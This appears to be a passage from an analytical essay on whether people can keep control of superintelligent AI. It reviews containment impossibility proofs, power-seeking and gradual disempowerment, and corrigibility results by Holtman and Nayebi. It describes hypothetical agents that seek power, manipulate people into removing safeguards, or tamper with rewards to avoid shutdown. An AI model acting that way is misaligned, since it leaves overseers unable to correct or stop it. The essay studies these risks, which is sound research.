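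A motive for seeking power is easier to establish. Aguirre argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so a very capable agent will tend to seek it, just as companies pursuing profit seek political influence. Gans argues that an AI might hold back. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one specialised for it. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would then face the same control problem as its human makers. If it switched on a power-seeking AI, it would lose its resources and make no paperclips, so it would leave that AI off.

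This result depends on the AI being unable to solve a problem that people have failed to solve. Gans doubts that a superintelligence would have a clear advantage in writing goals for its offspring. But he acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent and can commit to keeping its original goals.

People might also keep a skilful AI from gaining power by guarding the points that any transfer of power has to pass through. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that even a system that manipulated people into helping it would need to get past institutional and technical barriers. On this view, how much critical infrastructure an AI controls matters more than how intelligent it is. But the barriers only work if people keep them in place, and a skilful system gives people reasons to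 remove them.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity currently has all the power. To lose it, people must first give some up irreversibly, which would be a mistake if they wanted to keep it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) likewise argues that control "is not taken; it is given away". *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power.

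The contest model shows how quickly this could happen. Let A start with ten times H's skill and a hundredth of its resources, as before, but suppose A's resources grow only because H hands over 2 percent of its remaining resources each period. The two sides are equally strong after just over four periods, by which point H has given away only about 8 percent of its resources. Each unit transferred weakens H by 1 and strengthens A by 10. The calculation assumes that A can use what it receives against H, so H could avoid the problem by keeping a reliable way to take the resources back.

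People are more tempted to delegate to more capable systems, but as Chin and colleagues point out, they can lose control to much weaker ones too. A company that lets a crude program set its prices may find after a few years that nobody on its staff knows how to set them.

Whether people stop handing over resources may depend on whether their rivals do. *Who Can Say No?* observes that each AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A company that left every important decision to people might keep control of its systems but lose its customers to a company that didn't.

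## What the published proofs define and prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically whether people can control a superintelligence. In the best-known attempt, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible. The argument relies on a result about the *halting problem*, the task of working out whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

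### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world $D$ as input, acts on the world, and can simulate a *universal Turing machine*. It can therefore run any program that any computer could run, given enough time and memory. The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise.

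Suppose a procedure could always tell correctly whether a program would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$.
2. If $T$ stops, it harms people.

Running $T$ affects nothing outside the computer, so the new program harms people exactly when $T$ stops. The harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

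For example, suppose $T$ searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To judge the new program, a perfect harm checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true, even though the search takes only a few lines of code and no intelligence.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the machine being more capable than its overseer. An ordinary laptop with an internet connection meets the definition of a superintelligent machine if it has enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man following rules with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so if undecidability ruled out control, employers couldn't control clerks who follow written rules. An overseer far more intelligent than the machine would also fail if it worked by algorithm.

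Extending the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence requires another premise, that the machine's harmful actions depend on the outcomes of arbitrary computations. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that $R$ can simulate any program and that its language contains an instruction to harm people. Both assumptions hold for a machine that simulates whatever program it receives, turns on a green light if the program finishes, and never uses the harmful instruction, yet anyone can tell from its code that this machine is harmless.

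Containment in this sense also requires an overseer to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. An overseer who blocks every program that nobody has proved harmless will never let a harmful one through, but will also block some harmless ones. That fails the definition, though it may be an acceptable tradeoff. The theorem rules out sorting all programs perfectly, but an overseer could still prevent every harmful program from running.

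Undecidability also depends on the program having unlimited time to run. An overseer can find out whether a program will do harm in its first trillion steps on a given input by simulating those steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could use approximate tests, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Lasting control could then still be possible if the yearly risk of a fatal error falls fast enough. But a low error rate on typical programs might not hold against a system that writes its own code, because the system could look for programs that the test gets wrong.

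An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), is more cautious about practice. It notes that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and are still confident that their phones won't start a nuclear war. It argues that computability theory can't settle whether such confidence could extend to a superintelligence. It also mentions about 40 Turing machines, each with only five working states, that experts believed would never stop, though they couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, but the general halting problem remains undecidable.

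### Building systems that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no test can classify an arbitrary AI system. But they argue that designers don't have to use arbitrary systems, because they can start with a few parts they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety. Designers can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all safe by construction.

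Suppose a pump controller uses a planner to choose a reservoir level, and the controller's last step replaces any level above five metres with five metres. One line is enough to prove that the controller can never request more than five metres, even if nobody understands the planner.

Melo and colleagues describe a general version of this design. A *judge* program checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Everything the system returns then passes the judge, provided that the model always stops. If the model could run forever, the judge might never receive an output to check.

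Standard neural networks do stop, because each pass through the network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. The guarantee can disappear when a program calls the network again and again until a task is finished, as AI agents do. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, or a goal that makes time costly:

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t).$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a penalty that rises with time. If the reward can't exceed 100 and the penalty starts at 1 and doubles every hour, after seven hours the penalty is 128, more than any reward. The counter is safer because it works whatever the system is trying to do, while the penalty only gives a system that pursues $U$ a reason to stop. Neither undoes what the system has already started, such as another program running elsewhere.

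Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss such restrictions. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change must use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. But programmers can use a general-purpose language to write programs that always stop. Melo and colleagues mention $2^{80}$ steps as a manageable limit. A processor that performed a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it, so the limit would affect few useful tasks.

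The amount of checking required is a more serious obstacle. A model with 1,000-bit inputs has about $10^{301}$ possible inputs, far too many to test one by one. A judge avoids this by examining only the outputs that occur, but somebody has to write a judge that recognises harm. The town council can't write one for pumping schedules, because it can't assess them in advance. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also approve a series of individually harmless steps that together cause a disaster. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

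*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm for certifying the safety of a highly expressive AGI can be infallible, complete (it recognises every safe system) and tractable (it finishes in a practical amount of time) all at once. An overseer might still manage two of the three. Trying every input on a finite machine is reliable but slow. Accepting only systems with short safety proofs is reliable and quick, but it rejects some safe systems. Testing a sample of inputs is quick but can miss a danger.

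Undecidability limits guarantees that cover machines of every size, even if each machine has finite memory, as real computers do. Gumbau Mezquita argues this from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. Checking one particular machine is possible in principle but may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita also proves a limit on verifying that a certified system stays safe once it can modify itself. Developers wouldn't need such a general guarantee if they re-examined each new version before running it, but they would have to do so as fast as new versions appeared.

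### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy gives a much shorter proof, in which an AI that follows orders literally receives the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Either way it can't simply follow the order, so no AI can obey every order.

Let $S(c)$ be the set of actions that count as obeying command $c$. Complete obedience requires at least one action in $S(c)$ for every possible $c$, so a single command for which $S(c)$ is empty refutes it. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from "draw a four-sided triangle", which is impossible to carry out but not self-contradictory in the same way. The triangle command also refutes complete obedience, because no action counts as obeying it.

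The argument applies to anyone or anything that takes orders, including soldiers and AI systems far less intelligent than their owners. Yampolskiy writes that a simple tic-tac-toe program is "in every sense fully controllable". If someone added a microphone and told the program to disobey, it would fail his test, but its owner would have just as much control as before.

Nobody needs a system that obeys every possible sentence. The council needs its system to obey orders such as "stop" and "lower the reservoir by a metre". Carey and Everitt's obedience condition covers only shutdown requests. If told "Disobey!", the system could report that the order makes no sense and wait for another. Contradictory orders are a more realistic problem, since one councillor may want the reservoir filled while another wants it drained. The council can resolve this by deciding whose orders take priority.

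Yampolskiy makes a different argument against delegated control, where the AI decides what is best for people. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy argues that an AI serving that idealized humanity would have to override the people alive today or change them until they were different people, so people today would be neither safe nor in control.

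This is a serious objection to imposing a distant ideal on people all at once. Yampolskiy extends it to every superintelligent adviser, arguing that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. But an adviser can share people's aims and know much more about how to achieve them. A ship's pilot, for example, wants to reach the same harbour as the captain and is useful for knowing where the rocks are.

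He gives no separate proof for the intermediate types of control, which he describes as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. Failure at both extremes doesn't imply that these types also fail. Under one of them, for example, a car might choose its own route but stop on request.

Yampolskiy also quotes a proof about the "global control problem", which requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control. In the proof, someone takes an AI with proven safety measures, removes them, and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This shows that making one AI safe doesn't make all AI safe. But the person who removes the safeguards causes the failure, and the same thing could happen to software of any intelligence. The proof also assumes that nobody can prevent or reverse the distribution, which is a large part of what it needs to establish.

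### Incompleteness and self-trust

Haider compares self-contradictory orders, such as the order to disobey, to the unprovable statements in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules of proof that can express basic arithmetic and whose rules a computer can check. In any such system, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved. Haider concludes from the analogy that absolute containment by explicit commands is impossible.

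The analogy is loose because a Gödel sentence is a meaningful statement about numbers, while nothing could count as obeying "Disobey this order". More importantly, the theorem shows that *some* statements are unprovable, but not that any particular safety property is. The five-metre limit on the pump controller, for example, still has a simple proof. Incompleteness would threaten control only if it affected a statement that overseers need to prove.

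Haider's conclusion follows from the paper's strict definition of complete control, which requires full predictability in every scenario. If the scenarios include every program an AI might run, the halting problem alone rules out full prediction, even if the AI is harmless, obedient and less intelligent than its overseer.

Another argument in the paper uses Löb's theorem. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. It sets out to build a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it tries to reason that the successor also acts only on such proofs, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

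Löb's theorem blocks this general form of trust. Write $\Box P$ for "this system can prove $P$". The theorem states that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

Let $P$ be "1 = 2". Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if this system can prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", and by the theorem it could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system can't do that, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true, and it can't prove the same about a successor that reasons at least as strongly.

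The difficulty arises even when the successor is exactly as strong as its maker, so superior intelligence isn't the cause. Deep Thought 1.0 could get around it by building a fixed limit into its successor, like the one on the reservoir, and proving that the limit holds whatever the successor believes. It could also check the successor's proofs one at a time, or use stronger axioms than the successor does, since mathematicians can often prove in a stronger system that a weaker one is reliable. Haider recommends accepting small error rates and concentrating on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour.

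### Does a good policy have to exist?

An equally abstract argument supports the opposite conclusion. An AI system that receives finitely many possible inputs and chooses among finitely many outputs over a limited time has only finitely many strategies. For example, if a one-bit input comes before each of three one-bit outputs, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible input histories, and therefore $2^{14}$ = 16,384 strategies.

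The strategies can be ranked by how good their expected results are, by whatever standard people favour. Because the list is finite, it has a best entry. A machine that followed that strategy would have expected results at least as good as those of any other machine with the same inputs and outputs, however intelligent. So if any machine could achieve superhuman results that people would welcome, an aligned superintelligence exists in principle.

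This counters the claim that every possible superintelligence would be misaligned merely because it was superintelligent. But it assumes that people have one consistent standard, and that the best strategy is good enough. If every powerful machine eventually caused a disaster, perhaps through side effects that no choice of outputs could prevent, the best strategy on the list might be to do nothing.

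The argument doesn't help anyone find the strategy either. A table of responses to every possible sequence of 1,000 one-bit inputs would need about $10^{301}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A real machine would need a much shorter program, and the argument doesn't show that one exists for the best strategy. People might instead build a system that predicts them and the world very accurately, and use it to search for a good policy. But they would first have to trust that system.

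Even if someone built the machine, it might not be under anyone's control. The existence argument shows only that the machine could follow some strategy that has good results. To guarantee a good outcome, an overseer needs a strategy that works whatever the machine does.

Even if a good machine is possible, that doesn't give designers control of the outcome, just as burglars don't control the money in a vault merely because some combination opens it. Designers who could identify and build the good machine would have a strategy for securing a good outcome. But a strategy can depend only on what someone observes, so designers who can't tell the good machine from the bad ones don't have this strategy. The good machine might also ignore its off switch, unless the standard by which people judge it good gives enough weight to their being able to overrule it.

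The existence argument and the undecidability argument are compatible. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do, applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If every superintelligence were unsafe, an overseer could classify them all correctly by always answering "unsafe". So anyone who claims that no algorithm can tell safe superintelligences from unsafe ones must assume that safe ones are possible.

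### Proofs that correction can work

Other work proves that specific designs would accept correction. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises a utility function. The layer counteracts the agent's incentive to resist authorised changes to its goals, and the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The result covers "arbitrarily advanced" agents, so it contradicts the claim that enough intelligence always defeats control. But Holtman proves it for a large set of "non-hostile universes", and notes that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. A rival AI trying to remove the layer could be such a force.

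Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains results of both kinds. It requires an agent to shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, ensure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Nayebi first proves that no agent that simply maximises one stream of rewards can meet all these requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the reward after shutdown is 0 forever, and the reward function wrongly gives some catastrophes a positive value. The agent can also tamper with its rewards so that they always exceed twice the normal maximum. For example, if the reward is at most 1 per step for normal actions and 3 per step after tampering, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will tamper and avoid shutdown.

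Nayebi's alternative scores the agent separately on five things: waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that safety outweighs the task. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, in that order, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. The agent scores +1 on the first measure if it waits and −1 if it acts alone, so acting alone loses it 20 points. Acting alone can't gain points for keeping the switch usable, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for reversibility and 2 for the task, which total 19, so the agent waits.

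A better planner would do the same, because no plan can gain more than 19 points. The theorem also holds if the human knows less than the agent or sometimes makes mistakes. This avoids a weakness of the original off-switch game, in which an AI that is confident about what people want may ignore them.

But this theorem covers a single round in which the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it can't tamper with rewards. The theorem also assumes that the agent has exactly the right goals. If the agent learns them imperfectly, another theorem limits its chance of failing in one round to $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines errors in its goals and its planning. With the weights above and a penalty of 0.5 for irreversible effects, $C$ is 3.2, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.2 percent.

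That bound depends on the largest error in the learned goals across all possible histories, including ones that never appeared in training. A capable planner may be better at finding histories where the learned goals are badly wrong, and it would be hard to confirm in advance that none exist. A later theorem in the paper extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, again assuming limited errors.

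Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after hackers have modified it. If the question covers only a fixed number of steps, a randomised algorithm can certify safety in polynomial time.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) shows that agreeing on objectives becomes impractical when there are too many of them, even if people and AI systems are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and accept approximate agreement. If each objective took a minute to settle, ten thousand would take about a week and ten million would take 19 years. This is a limit on alignment, not on control, and it is a reason to give an AI a small set of values, such as the five above.

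### What each result covers

The table compares these results with three from earlier sections.

| Work | Meaning of control | Meaning of "more capable" | Duration | Agents covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Stopping every harmful run and allowing every harmless one | Able to run any program and act on the world | Unlimited | All programs | Impossible |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Infallible, complete and tractable certification of safety | Highly expressive AGI | Before and after self-modification | All such systems | Impossible |
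| Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" | Obedience to every possible order | Not needed for the proof | One order | Anything that takes orders | Impossible |
| Haider | Full prediction and complete adherence to safety requirements | AGI and superintelligence | All scenarios | Mainly self-improving systems | Impossible |
| *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* | None, only agreement on objectives | Unlimited computing power | Until they agree | Rational agents with many objectives | Too costly |
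| Existence argument | None, only a good outcome | Better results than any other machine | Limited | At least one machine | A good policy exists |
| Melo and colleagues | Every output passes a judge | No measure given | Until a forced stop | Systems designed to halt | Possible, given a judge |
| Holtman | No resistance to authorised changes of goal | Arbitrarily advanced | While the safety layer survives | Agents with the layer, in non-hostile universes | Possible |
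| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | The agent waits for a human decision and accepts it | Perfect planning | One round, or more with limited errors | Agents with the five-part goal | Possible |
| Carey and Everitt | Obedience and vigilance, with caution | No limit on ability | One shutdown decision | Agents that obey and keep the overseer vigilant | No harm on average |
| Press and Dyson | Fixing the opponent's average score | Any memory or planning ability | Long run | Players limited to the game's two moves | Possible |
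| Interactive proofs | Limiting the chance of accepting a false answer | Unlimited computing power | One question | Provers that can't see the coin tosses | Possible |

The results marked "impossible" all require perfection across an unlimited range of programs, orders or scenarios. Those marked "possible" limit the agent's goals, moves or running time. None of the results in either group shows that people will lose control of an AI *because* it is more capable than they are.

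### Two claims that are both true

Suppose the town council has to choose among AI pump systems. Here is a possibility claim with every blank filled:

Suppose a town council has the full code of every AI pump system and decides whether each one ever starts. The council has one strategy that guarantees no AI pump system will ever flood the town. This strategy works against every program that beats all the councillors at every planning and engineering test.

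And here is an impossibility claim:

No procedure that a computer could carry out can guarantee forever that the same council will start every such program that would never flood the town and refuse every one that would.

The possibility claim is true because the council can refuse to start any of the systems. It could do better by starting only the ones that come with a safety proof it can check.

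The proof of the impossibility claim starts with a system that beats the councillors at every test and would never flood the town, assuming one exists. It adds a hidden routine that begins only when the system takes over the real pumps. This routine runs some program $T$ in the background and floods the town if $T$ ever stops. The new system gets the same test results as the original, and it floods the town if and only if $T$ stops. If the council could always tell which such systems would flood the town, it could solve the halting problem.

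The two claims differ only in the outcome the council must secure. Both concern the same council, systems, tests and period, and both require certainty. If the council needed to know only what each system would do in its first 50 winters, the impossibility claim would be false, because the council could in principle simulate every possible run. The simulations might not finish before the first flood, however.
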